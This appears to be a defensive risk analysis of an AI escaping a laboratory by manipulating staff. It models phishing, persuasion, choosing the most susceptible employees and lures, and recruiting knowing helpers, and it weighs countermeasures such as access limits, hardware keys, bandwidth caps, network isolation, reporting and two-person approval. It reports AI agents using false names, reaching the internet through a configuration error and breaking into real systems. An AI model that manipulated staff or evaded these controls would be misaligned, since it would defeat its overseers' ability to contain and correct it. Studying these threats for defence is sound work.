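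In September 2025, CNN reported that a man in New York State had come to believe ChatGPT was sentient and had spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system, hoping to move the chatbot into his basement and free it. He could not have succeeded without the model's weights, but someone with the same belief and authorized access to a laboratory's weights could do real damage.

Sympathy could also make persuasion easier. In the petition studies, the AI affected signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for a helper might therefore most easily persuade an employee who already suspects that it has feelings or that its confinement is wrong.

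Long contact can create attachment, too. Gausen describes a month-long experiment with 3,500 people, some of whom talked with models designed to seek a relationship with them. People came to want the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. The experiment did not test whether anyone would break the law for a chatbot, which would take much more than wanting its company.

### What changes inside a laboratory

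An AI could talk to everyone on an access list at once and keep trying for months. That raises the risk, but it doesn't raise p, the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The formula for repeated attempts already includes the number of people approached and the number of tries, so including them in a multiplier on p would count them twice. Rates per person-year, however, come mostly from people whom nobody approached, so their multiplier does need to account for an AI that approaches everyone.

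Long contact could also make laboratory staff harder for an AI to persuade, because they see their models make mistakes every day. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues found that an AI was better than paid human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers. But people followed it less over repeated interactions, once they saw that it was unreliable.

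Knowing that the model they work with is an AI probably protects staff less than it seems to. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues did not hide that participants were talking to an AI, and a consent form warned that what they read might be inaccurate. The AI still persuaded many of them. An AI can also approach staff under a false name, as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute incident did with the maintainer. The institute warns that people who are unsure whether they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely.

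Laboratories can log an AI's conversations, a risk most human manipulators don't face. Logging can end a campaign early, but only if someone recognises the manipulation. Gressel and colleagues found that three widely used safety filters detected none of their scam conversations, which looked like ordinary friendly chat. Counting manipulative remarks may not help much either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model made them did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Against employees who would knowingly help, logs may work mainly as a deterrent, because agreeing to help leaves evidence.

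The largest difference between these experiments and a real escape attempt is what people have to lose. Participants in the experiments gave away part of a £1 bonus, signed a petition or installed an app. An employee who knowingly copies the weights risks dismissal and prison. Someone who has been deceived doesn't see that risk, so the low stakes in the experiments matter much more for estimating how often people would help knowingly than how often they would help unknowingly.

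### Multipliers for each kind of help

No experiment has measured how often an AI can get laboratory staff to perform an enabling act, so the multipliers below are judgements. Someone who weighed the evidence differently could reasonably choose others.

Multiplying a high rate directly can give a result above 100%. To avoid this, the multiplier m applies to the odds, which are the chance that someone helps divided by the chance that they don't. The adjusted rate is

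p′ = mp / (1 − p + mp)

When p is small, this is almost the same as multiplying p by m.

| Kind of help | Middle base rate | Multiplier (range) | Adjusted rate (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknowing, through a message | 2% per attempt | 3 (1 to 7) | 6% (2% to 12%) |
| Unknowing, in a live conversation | 30% per attempt | 1.5 (0.5 to 4) | 39% (18% to 63%) |
| Knowing | 75 per million person-years | 10 (1 to 100) | 750 per million (75 to about 7,400) |

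The ranges in the last column reflect only uncertainty about the multiplier. The base rates are uncertain too.

For messages, the base rate comes from generic lures. Small models roughly tripled the odds of a click by adding personal details, and people raised the odds about sevenfold, which is a plausible upper limit for a strong model. The lower limit is a multiplier of 1, or no change, because generic emails written by AI did no better than those written by people. These limits assume that personal details increase password submissions as much as they increase clicks, which Czybik and colleagues did not test.

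The multiplier for live conversations is smaller because the human testers were already talking to their targets and could adapt to them. An AI was modestly better than skilled persuaders at changing opinions. The upper limit of 4 is close to the increase in odds in the app experiment. The range extends below 1 because staff may be warier of an AI than of a colleague on the phone. The evidence for the AI's advantage also comes from text conversations, and the advantage may not carry over to speech.

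The multiplier for knowing help has the weakest evidence behind it. Foreign intelligence services may have succeeded with anywhere from 0.02% to 2% of the cleared Americans they approached, depending on how many they approached. An AI that approached everyone once a year with the same success rate would find helpers at roughly 3 to 270 times the working rate of 75 per million. Because spies pick their targets, a multiplier towards the lower end is more realistic, and 10 is a reasonable middle value.

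The adjusted rate for knowing help assumes that an AI is looking for helpers throughout the year, so, unlike the unadjusted rate, it should be multiplied by the chance that an AI tries to find them.

The adjustment makes the most difference where the initial risk was low. If an AI sends one message to each of 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one is deceived rises from 33% to 70%, and the chance that at least one knowingly helps within a year rises from 0.15% to 1.5%. With 200 people, the chance of deceiving at least one was already 98%, so it can barely rise, but the chance that at least one knowingly helps within a year rises from 1.5% to 14%.

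## Why people do not fail independently

The basic formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes that everyone is equally likely to help and that each person decides independently. In practice, some people are easier to fool than others, and a lure that fools one person is more likely to fool the next. People also warn each other, which can end an attempt before it reaches everyone.

### Some people are easier to fool

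Hydari and colleagues followed 19,341 university staff through 17 phishing simulations between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one simulation clicked in their next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked.

Some people may be more likely to click every time because of their jobs or habits. Clicking may also make people more likely to click again. Everyone who clicked saw a friendly training page and suffered no penalty, which could have taught them that clicking is harmless. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points before any adjustment. Using the low estimate, they attribute 85% to 90% of repeat clicking to stable differences between people. Stable differences are probably the main cause, but the high estimate would leave only about 40% of repeat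 clicking to be explained by anything other than the effect of earlier clicks.

The cause of repeated clicking matters because it takes only one person to enable an AI's escape. Stable differences between people affect how likely the first mistake is, whereas if clicking itself made people more careless, that would affect only later mistakes.

When people differ in susceptibility, repeated attempts fool fewer new people, because many of the later successes are with people who have already been fooled. This is largely why 56% of staff at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once, rather than the 64% the formula predicts. If all staff had been equally susceptible, only about 1% would have failed four or more tests, but Ho and colleagues found that 3.5% did.

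The first Swiss experiment shows a smaller gap. If all employees had been equally susceptible, 37% would have clicked at least once, but 32% did. About a third of that gap arises because Lain and colleagues showed warnings to only some employees, not because the employees themselves differed.

These corrections are modest, and neither experiment found a large group of people who were immune. The corrections matter more when few people have access. Suppose one person in ten has a 10% chance of giving in to each attempt and nobody else ever gives in, so the average chance per attempt is 1%. An AI makes 12 attempts on each of three people chosen at random. The basic formula gives a 30% chance of success, but the true chance is 20%. However many times the AI tries, its chance can't exceed 27%, because there is a 73% chance that none of the three is susceptible. A list of 200 people would almost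 certainly include someone susceptible.

### Choosing the weakest person

An AI that can tell which people are most susceptible can start with them. Suppose 20 people can perform the enabling act. Two of them have an 11% chance of being deceived and the other 18 have a 1% chance, which makes the average 2%.

| People the AI tries | Chance of success in random order | Chance of success starting with the most susceptible |
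| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 34% | 34% |

An AI that works with the same people every day might learn which of them check its requests carefully, and use that to choose whom to approach. Choosing well helps the AI most when someone is likely to stop it after a few attempts, but makes no difference if it tries everyone.

The same differences affect how much a laboratory can reduce its risk by shortening its access list. Removing the two most susceptible people would cut the risk from 34% to 17%, but removing two of the others would cut it only to 33%.

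But finding the right two people is difficult. Four out of five people who clicked in Hydari and colleagues' study did not click the next time. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, looked for traits that repeat clickers share. They surveyed people at a university and then sent each four phishing emails and four harmless ones over four weeks. Repeat clickers spent less time working online but checked their email more often. They also tended to enjoy effortful thinking less and to believe more strongly that they controlled what happened to them. These are averages from one university soon after it stopped in-person classes because of COVID-19, so a laboratory could not sensibly use them to decide who should have access.

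Who is most susceptible may also depend on the lure. Someone who gives in to an urgent request may be unlikely to fall for an appeal to curiosity. Hydari and colleagues coded each email for five persuasion tactics, such as urgency or a claim of authority. By their higher estimate, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 11 percentage points when the two emails used the same tactics, but by only 4 when they had none in common.

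People on an access list may also differ less from each other than the employees in these studies. Lain and colleagues found that 18- and 19-year-olds were the most likely to fall for phishing, and that staff who mainly used one specialised program did worse than office workers. A list of experienced engineers would include few people from either group.

### One lure can fool several people

A common cause is something that makes several people fail together. If an AI sends everyone the same message, the quality of that message is a common cause. At UC San Diego Health, the share of staff who clicked on a phishing lure ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% across ten different lures.

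Suppose an AI picks one of those ten lures at random and sends it to everyone on a list of n people. If p_j is the success rate of lure j, the chance that at least one person clicks is

P = the average of 1 − (1 − p_j)^n over the ten lures

The basic formula would instead use the average success rate, 12.6%, for everyone.

| People who receive the lure | Chance that at least one clicks, if independent | Chance that at least one clicks, with one shared lure |
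| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33% | 31% |
| 20 | 93% | 79% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

The average number of people who click is the same in both columns, about 2.5 out of 20. With a shared lure, though, the clicks bunch together. The vacation email would catch about six people out of 20, while each of the two weakest lures would catch nobody about 70% of the time. An AI that needs only one click gains nothing from the extra clicks on a good lure, so they do not make up for the times when a bad lure catches nobody.

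Shared causes raise the chance that two given people both click from 1.6% to 2.5%. They lower the risk that at least one person fails but raise the risk that several fail together, so a rule requiring two people to agree is less safe than it would be if people failed independently.

Shortening the access list also reduces risk more when people receive a shared lure. Cutting the list from 200 people to 20 lowers the risk by 7 percentage points if people fail independently, but by about 20 points if they all receive the same lure.

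Those figures are for clicks, which are much more common than enabling acts. The middle rate for giving up a password is 2%. If the ten lures had that average success rate and differed by the same proportions, the risk with 20 people would be 30%, compared with 33% if people failed independently. With 200 people, it would be 86% instead of 98%. The correction is therefore small when few people have access and larger when many do.

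Rozema and Davis also found that the choice of lure affects how many people click. They sent each employee at the financial technology firm one email and rated the lures on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, which combines the number of warning signs in an email with how well it fits the recipient's work. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Some of the ratings are odd. One lure in the hard group had 18 warning signs, more than any other, and fit people's work poorly, so it should have been easy to spot. The study is good evidence that some lures work better than others, but weaker evidence that a laboratory could use the scale to predict which ones will work.

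### When the AI chooses the lure

Picking a lure at random is a reasonable model of an AI that doesn't know which one will work. An AI that knew to send the vacation email would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one of 20 people to click. The slogan "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" appears in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a Black Hat talk about the San Diego experiment.

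Trying a second lure also removes most of the protection. If the AI sends the same 20 people two of the ten lures, and nobody becomes warier after the first, the chance of at least one click rises from 79% to 96%. The correction for a shared lure therefore applies mainly to an AI that gets one chance and can't test its messages beforehand.

Besides a shared lure, a shared manager or procedure can cause several people to fail together. When American tax officials hesitated to change their passwords at a caller's request, some managers told them to go ahead. A manager who gives that advice once may give it to a whole team. A weak procedure for resetting credentials affects every member of a help desk.

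People who help knowingly can also share a reason to help. A scandal at the company, or a persuasive argument that its AI is suffering, could influence many employees in the same year. The adjusted rate for knowing help was 750 per million person-years, which gives a 14% chance of at least one helper among 200 people in a year when an AI is looking for one. Suppose instead that the rate was zero in nine years out of ten and 7,500 per million in the tenth. The long-run average would be the same, but the chance of at least one helper would be 78% in the tenth year and 8% in a year picked at random. A laboratory going through a crisis should therefore not rely on an average taken over calmer years.

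### The race between reporting and failing

People also affect each other by talking. Tóth and colleagues divided the employees in their phishing study into 30 groups, partly to keep them from warning one another. In a real attack, a laboratory would want its staff to give such warnings.

A warning can prevent the first failure only if it comes beforehand. Rozema and Davis measured how often this happened by comparing the times of the first report and the first click for each of 17 lures. The report came first for nine of them (52.9%). With so few lures, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 77%.

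The results for different kinds of training are even less certain. Reports came first 75% of the time among staff who had watched training videos, 67% among untrained staff and 29% among staff who had watched the videos and done exercises. These percentages match counts as small as three out of four, four out of six and two out of seven, so they are no reason to drop the exercises.

A simple model gives a similar overall result. Suppose each person reports at a constant rate a and clicks at a constant rate c. In a group of n people, reports arrive at a rate of na and clicks at a rate of nc. The chance that the first response is a report is

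na / (na + nc) = a / (a + c)

Adding people brings the first click and the first report forward by the same proportion, so the number of people doesn't affect which is likely to come first. Overall, 9.6% of Rozema and Davis's participants reported the email and 10.4% clicked. If those percentages are proportional to the rates of reporting and clicking, the report should come first 48% of the time, which is close to the 52.9% observed in the study.

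Real response times are not so regular. If some people click within seconds and nobody reports for several minutes, a click is more likely to come before the first report in a larger group. Rozema and Davis also point out that some clicks may come from security software, and that some staff may phone the help desk instead of using the report button. Both would make reporting look slower than it was.

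### How much a report can reduce the risk

Reports limit the risk most when the first one ends the attempt immediately. Suppose that 2% of people would give up a password and 10.5% would report the message, as in Fortra's figures. For simplicity, assume also that nobody does both and that the two groups respond equally quickly.

| People who receive the message | Chance that someone gives up a password, if nobody reports | Chance that someone gives up a password before the first report |
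| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 200 | 98% | 16% |

With reporting, the risk cannot exceed 2 / (2 + 10.5), or 16%, however many people receive the message. The limit rises to roughly 35% at the rate adjusted for an AI manipulator, about 6%. Beyond about 20 people, extra recipients add almost nothing to the risk because they may also report the message.

The same limits apply when an AI approaches people one at a time, as long as the first report stops it from approaching anyone else. Reporting gives much less protection in live conversations. In the 2007 test at the American tax agency, only eight of 102 employees checked with the inspector general or the security office. If 30% of people give in and 8% report, the limit is 79%.

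Raising the share of people who report lowers the limit. If 20% reported the message in the table instead of 10.5%, the limit would fall from 16% to 9%. A 20% reporting rate looks achievable, since employees who used computers frequently in Lain and colleagues' experiment reported 22% of the test emails, about twice the share that infrequent users reported. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months, and those who were told they had correctly identified a phishing email went on to report more.

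### When a report comes too late

The limits in the table depend on an instant response, but a security team needs time to read a report and act on it. During that delay, which can be called d, everyone else can still fail. In the model with constant rates, the chance that a report comes first and the response arrives before any click is

a / (a + c) × e^(−ncd)

Headcount matters when the response is delayed, because a larger group is likely to produce more clicks during the delay. Suppose each person clicks at a rate of 5% an hour, so 20 people produce about one click an hour, and a report comes before the first click 48% of the time regardless of group size. If the team takes half an hour to respond, it prevents every click 29% of the time with 20 people but only 0.3% of the time with 200. If it responds in five minutes, it prevents every click 44% of the time with 20 people and 21% with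 200. A long access list therefore needs a much faster response than a short one to get the same protection.

The experiments suggest that taking half an hour to respond is often too long. When a report preceded the first click in Rozema and Davis's study, it typically did so by about 30 minutes. A team that took longer than that to respond would have been too late about half the time. Individual reports can also be slow. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

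A laboratory can still stop an escape after someone has failed, if the act takes time to have an effect and the laboratory hears about it soon enough. It can withdraw approved code before it goes into use, interrupt the copying of a large file, or cancel a stolen credential before the AI has used it to get what it needs. But victims seldom report what happened. In the Swiss experiment, among employees who did something dangerous and saw no training page explaining their mistake, only 6% immediately reported the email.

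Reporting by staff may be especially useful against an AI looking for people who will knowingly help it, because it has to reveal some of what it wants. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help and one in ten would report the request. If the AI asked 200 people and no report stopped it, it would have an 18% chance of finding a helper. If it asked them one at a time and the first report stopped it, the chance would be about 1%. Nobody has measured how often staff would report such a request, and employees who sympathised with the AI might refuse to help but not report it.

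### People who can report but cannot act

Reporting, like clicking, is concentrated in certain people. In Hydari and colleagues' study, people who had reported one email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for people who had not. If one person in ten is a habitual reporter, a list of 20 people has a 12% chance of containing none, and a list of three has a 73% chance. So a very short list may include nobody likely to raise the alarm.

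However, the people who report don't need to be on the access list. Suppose 200 people can see a request but only 20 can carry it out, and each person reports and fails at the rates that Rozema and Davis found. The chance that a report comes before the first failure then rises from 48% to 90%. An AI would try to avoid this by contacting only the people it needs, so the benefit depends on whether others can see its requests. Others could see them in the AI Security Institute incident, where Demir, the student who warned the maintainer about the malicious code, had no power to approve it.

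## Reducing who can act alone and what one person can do

A laboratory can't require a second person's approval for everything, so some people will always be able to perform an enabling act alone. The laboratory can reduce the number of these people (n), make each of them less likely to perform one (p), or limit what the AI gains if one of them does. The calculations below use the middle rates for an AI manipulator, which are about 6% per message for deception (5.8% before rounding) and 750 per million person-years for knowing help while an AI is looking for a helper. They assume that people decide independently.

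### Shorter access lists

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) proposes limits on access mainly to stop human thieves, from lone criminals to governments. Against an AI, cutting the access list reduces the risk in proportion only while np, the number of people with access times the chance that any one of them helps the AI escape, is well below 1. It is well below 1 for people who help knowingly, but not for people the AI deceives into helping.

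It also matters which people lose access. In the imaginary laboratory where 200 people could get the weights copied, only 20 were on the official list. Halving that list leaves 190 people and lowers the yearly chance that someone knowingly helps the AI escape from 13.9% to 13.3%. If the laboratory instead stops everyone not on the list from granting themselves access or borrowing it, 20 people remain and the chance falls to 1.5%. The researchers who use the weights keep their access, though administrators and the help desk have a harder time doing their work.

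### Access that expires

People tend to collect access as they change jobs, because nobody cancels their old access. Martin and Mercer call this privilege creep and add that insiders who turn against their employer often extend their access deliberately, as Edward Snowden did. Making access expire unless someone renews it limits this buildup. OpenAI moved in this direction after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists fewer "standing privileges", meaning powers that people or programs hold all the time, among the company's changes.

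Suppose 60 people each need access for four months of the year, 20 at a time. If all 60 have permanent access, they hold 60 person-years of access each year. Ending each person's access after their four months reduces that to 20. The yearly chance that someone knowingly helps an AI escape then falls from 4.4% to 1.5%, if that chance depends on how long people hold access. It may not, since someone who has decided to help can wait for their next turn.

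Expiry dates don't protect the people who hold access when an AI contacts them. If it sends one message to each of the 20 current holders, it has a 70% chance of deceiving at least one. If it contacts all 60 people who hold access during the year, each within their own four months, the chance is 97%, the same as if all 60 had permanent access.

Whoever grants the renewals also counts toward n. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests a week may stop reading them carefully, which would make it easier for an AI to get a request approved by making it look routine.

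### Separating those who talk to the AI from those who can act for it

The group that talks to a model can be very large. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. If all of them could also copy the weights, the chance that at least one would knowingly help a model escape within a year would be 98%, even if only 75 people per million would do so, a tenth of the rate used here. Preventing this group from copying the weights removes nearly all of this risk.

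The AI might still get one of them to pass a message to someone who can act. If each of m people relays a message with probability r, and each message then succeeds with probability p, the risk is

P = 1 − (1 − rp)^m

With 50,000 people and a p of 5.8%, the risk is 94% if one person in 1,000 relays a message and 3% if one in 100,000 does. Nobody knows the real value of r. It is probably low for a contractor who has never met anyone at the laboratory and much higher for a colleague down the corridor.

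Separation is hardest to maintain inside the laboratory, because developers want their own staff to use new models for real work. OpenAI isolates models during research and later lets employees use them outside that isolation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes the move out of isolation as a large shift in risk, and from then on relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour.

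For employees who use its coding tool, OpenAI generally requires an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to the user for a decision. This stops the AI from taking such an action unnoticed, but the user who decides is the person the AI has been working with all day. Martin and Mercer give the example of an AI that persuades a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise. Such a claim would sometimes be true, so the request need not look suspicious.

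### Compartments

A laboratory can divide its staff into compartments, groups that each have access to only part of what it wants to protect. How this affects the risk depends on whether one group's part is enough for an escape.

Suppose 100 people work on ten models. If everyone has access to every model, one helper could release all ten, but if the laboratory divides people into groups of ten and gives each group one complete model, a helper can release only one. When an AI in every group is looking for a helper, the chance that someone helps is 7.2% a year under either arrangement. Dividing access this way reduces the loss from each escape, though not by much if a single model could do most of the damage. It lowers the chance of an escape only if fewer models look for a helper. If just one does, and it can reach only its own group, the chance is 0.7% a year.

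The chance falls much further if each compartment holds something necessary, such as half of the weights. An AI then needs help from every group. With k groups of m people each, the risk is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^m]^k

| Arrangement | Deception, one message to each person | Knowing help within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people who can each release everything | 70% | 1.5% |
| Two groups of 10, each with a necessary half | 20% | 0.006% |
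| 200 people who can each release everything | almost 100% | 14% |
| Two groups of 100, each with a necessary half | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Dividing the weights among large groups gives almost no protection against deception, because an AI can expect to deceive someone in each group. The very low figures for people knowingly helping an AI escape depend on the groups failing independently. Joint approval relies on the same assumption.

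Splitting a model's weights is more useful for stored copies than for a model in daily use. The parts have to come together somewhere before the model can run, and whoever controls the machines where that happens may be able to release all of it. Know-how is even harder to divide, and RAND warns that it can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone happens to see.

### Making a mistake harmless

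These measures all change who can perform the act that enables an escape, but not the act itself. A laboratory can also change its systems so that an AI can't escape just by deceiving someone with access. The AI would then need someone to help it knowingly, and far fewer people would do that than could be deceived.

The table compares this approach with a cut in headcount.

| Laboratory | Deception, one message to each person | Knowing help within a year |
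| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 people, no change | almost 100% | 14% |
| 20 people, no change | 70% | 1.5% |
| 200 people, deception made harmless 19 times in 20 | 44% | 14% |
| 200 people, deception always harmless | 0% | 14% |
| 20 people, deception made harmless 19 times in 20 | 6% | 1.5% |

Cutting the access list from 200 people to 20 leaves a 70% risk that the AI will deceive someone, whereas keeping all 200 and making deception harmless leaves only the 14% risk that someone will knowingly help it. To reduce the risk of deception to about 14% through headcount alone, the laboratory would have to limit access to two or three people.

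Even an imperfect fix for deception reduces the risk more than cutting access from 200 people to 20, and it makes that cut more useful afterwards. When deception works 6% of the time, the cut lowers the risk from almost 100% to 70%. If the fix first reduces that rate to 0.3%, the risk with 200 people falls to 44%, and the cut then lowers it to 6%.

These results depend on the fix covering every act that would be enough for an escape. If the AI could escape using either a stolen password or an approved piece of code, and the fix protected only the password, the AI could still try to get the code approved.

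### Login keys that people can't give away

Someone who logs in with a password can be tricked into revealing it. A phishing-resistant key, often a small device that plugs into a computer, stores a secret that the user never sees. At each login, the key uses the secret to respond to a challenge from the website, and the response is valid only for that site's real address. An attacker who sets up a fake page therefore gets nothing usable, and the employee has no code to read out to a caller.

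The clearest field test was a 2022 attack on Cloudflare, an internet company. Cloudflare reported that at least 76 employees had received text messages leading to a fake login page, and that three had entered their passwords. That is about 4%, well within the range from phishing simulations, so its staff were no harder to fool than anyone else. The attackers still couldn't log in, because every account also required a physical key. Around the same time, attackers using similar messages got into Twilio, another technology company.

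In 2018, Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a reported or confirmed takeover of their work account since it began requiring physical keys in early 2017. Having no takeovers in roughly 127,000 person-years would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 24 per million employees a year. This estimate leaves out any takeovers Google failed to notice, and there was no comparison group without keys. Still, it is hundreds of times lower than the rates at which employees give up passwords in response to a single simulated phishing email.

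Keys protect only the login. If a help desk registers a new key for a caller without checking who is calling, an impostor can still log in, and an employee who has already logged in can still approve malicious code. A key also would not have stopped the Twente researchers who ran an unfamiliar program for a caller. The relevant control there is a restriction on which programs can run on staff computers. Anthropic included this kind of control in the protections it announced in May 2025.

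### Limits on outgoing data

Large models have large weight files, which take time to copy, and a laboratory can make copying slower by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Anthropic uses such limits and can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is copying weights. It expects to make the limits low enough that even an attacker deep in its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before anyone noticed.

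Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Copying them out takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but 93 days at one megabit per second. If the laboratory has a 5% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, the slow copy has less than a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed, while the fast one almost always succeeds. Anthropic withholds some details of its security to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Anthropic's actual bandwidth limits.

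Such a limit hinders people who help knowingly as well as those who are deceived, which is unusual among measures that still let one person act alone. An employee who agrees to send out the weights would have to keep the transfer hidden for three months. But the limit covers only data that crosses the network, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It also offers almost no protection for a credential or a description of the laboratory's monitoring, either of which might fit in a single email.

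### Training without live internet access

An AI that can't reach the internet can't email strangers the way the agent in the AI Security Institute incident did. Isolation protects people the laboratory doesn't know and could not have trained. It also means that tricking an employee into running something inside the isolated environment does not necessarily give the AI a way out.

OpenAI adopted this approach for training in autumn 2026. In October, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company's most advanced models now work with a stored copy of the web during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a fuller account. OpenAI places each model in a restricted sandbox. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, which separates the work from the underlying computer, and the virtual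 machine is on a network with no route to the internet. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that compromising one task or supporting service would not be enough to get online. This design also protects against one deceived engineer, unless that engineer can change every layer.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim these barriers are unbreakable. Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to get through them, and their discoveries include new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

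日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September a research model working as an agent on a search task used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The September alert may not have fallen under that rule, but the delay is a reason not to use a company's stated response time directly in an estimate.

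OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, so on-call staff no longer have to make the kind of decision they got wrong before the Hugging Face break-in. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher running the task has built in a way to stop it.

One person's mistake can still undo this kind of isolation if the boundary depends on that person. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* reports that a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and an outside evaluator left models connected to the internet during security tests, and that three of them broke into real systems. Robert Costello, a technology executive, told Axios that leading developers should be designing systems "that assume human error." Anthropic has since said in *Improving our alignment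 and security efforts* that it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It has also asked outside testers who work on its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

A model isolated during training is no longer isolated once employees use it with access to the internet and company systems. An estimate of escape risk should treat the two periods separately, because the model can reach many more people in the second.

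### Slower research, workarounds and fewer witnesses

OpenAI says its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." In August 2026, many training and evaluation tasks for its Astra models were still on hold because staff had not yet moved them to more secure environments. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. EconoTimes reports that the company has also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards.

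Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap considers going further than removing live internet access from training, by moving important research onto networks with no outside connection at all. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built trial environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to start running some models in isolation soon. It has not published the results, so the size of the reduction is still uncertain.

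Staff who find a restriction too slow may work around it. Suppose a laboratory cuts its access list from 100 people to 20, but ten of the 20 each let three colleagues use their access to meet deadlines. Then 50 people have access, and the laboratory doesn't know who most of them are. Martin and Mercer caution that access controls are never completely secure and that a determined insider can often get past them. A somewhat longer list may be safer than a very short one if staff are more likely to respect it.

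Restrictions can also remove people who would have noticed something wrong. A researcher who can no longer open a colleague's project can't report that its model has been requesting unusual permissions. The laboratory can avoid much of this loss by stopping people from changing or copying things while still letting them see what happens, although seeing weights or secret know-how may be enough for someone to help an AI escape. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Those records could make up for some of the lost human oversight, provided that the model searching them is not the one trying to escape.

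## Requiring more than one person to agree

A laboratory can require at least two people to approve any action that could let an AI escape, so that one person's mistake isn't enough to let it out. How much this lowers the risk depends on which people can act together and how carefully the second person checks.

### Which groups can act

An access structure is the complete list of groups whose members can perform the enabling act together. Suppose Ana and Ben are engineers, Carla is a security officer, and copying the weights requires Carla and at least one engineer. The access structure contains three groups: Ana and Carla, Ben and Carla, and all three. The pair of Ana and Ben is not on the list, because they can't copy the weights without Carla.

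An AI succeeds if the people who help it make up one of the listed groups. The risk is therefore the sum, over the listed groups, of the chance that exactly those people help. If each of the three people has a 10% chance of helping and they decide independently, each listed pair contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% and the trio contributes 0.1%, for a total of 1.9%. If any of them could act alone, the risk would be about 27%.

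Many access structures follow a threshold rule, under which any k of n people can act. One example is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A laboratory could use it to let any two people together recover the key that decrypts a model's weights. If the key is the number 7, the laboratory draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives each person a different point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7, but one person can't find the key because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

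If the rule requires k people, a curve replaces the line:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the secret and the other coefficients are random, so it takes k points to work out the curve. Practical versions keep only the remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that k − 1 points reveal nothing about s.

Because mathematics enforces this rule, an AI can't get round it by persuading an administrator to change a setting. As with split weights, though, the protection ends once people combine their parts on a computer. Most other approval rules depend on software, so anyone who can change that software alone can bypass the need for others to agree.

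### Four rules for the same 50 people

Suppose an AI tries to deceive each of 50 people once, with a 1% chance of success each time, and they decide independently.

If one person is enough, the basic formula gives a risk of 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

If any two of the 50 people are enough to let the AI escape, the AI also fails when it deceives exactly one. Any of the 50 could be that person, so the chance of this is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49, or 30.6%. Subtracting that from the 39.5% chance of deceiving at least one person leaves a risk of 8.9%.

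Now suppose that each of the 50 can make a request, but one fixed approver outside the group must agree to it. If a bad request gets past the approver with probability q, the AI succeeds through any given requester with probability pq, and the risk is

P = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

If the approver is also fooled 1% of the time and judges each request independently, the chance of escape per requester falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With 50 requesters, the risk of at least one escape is 0.5%. If the approver instead approves half of the requests, the chance per requester is 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, and the risk with 50 requesters is 22%.

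| Rule | Chance that the AI succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Any one of the 50 | 39.5% |
| Any two of the 50 | 8.9% |
| One requester and a fixed approver, fooled 1% of the time | 0.5% |
| One requester and a fixed approver who lets half through | 22% |

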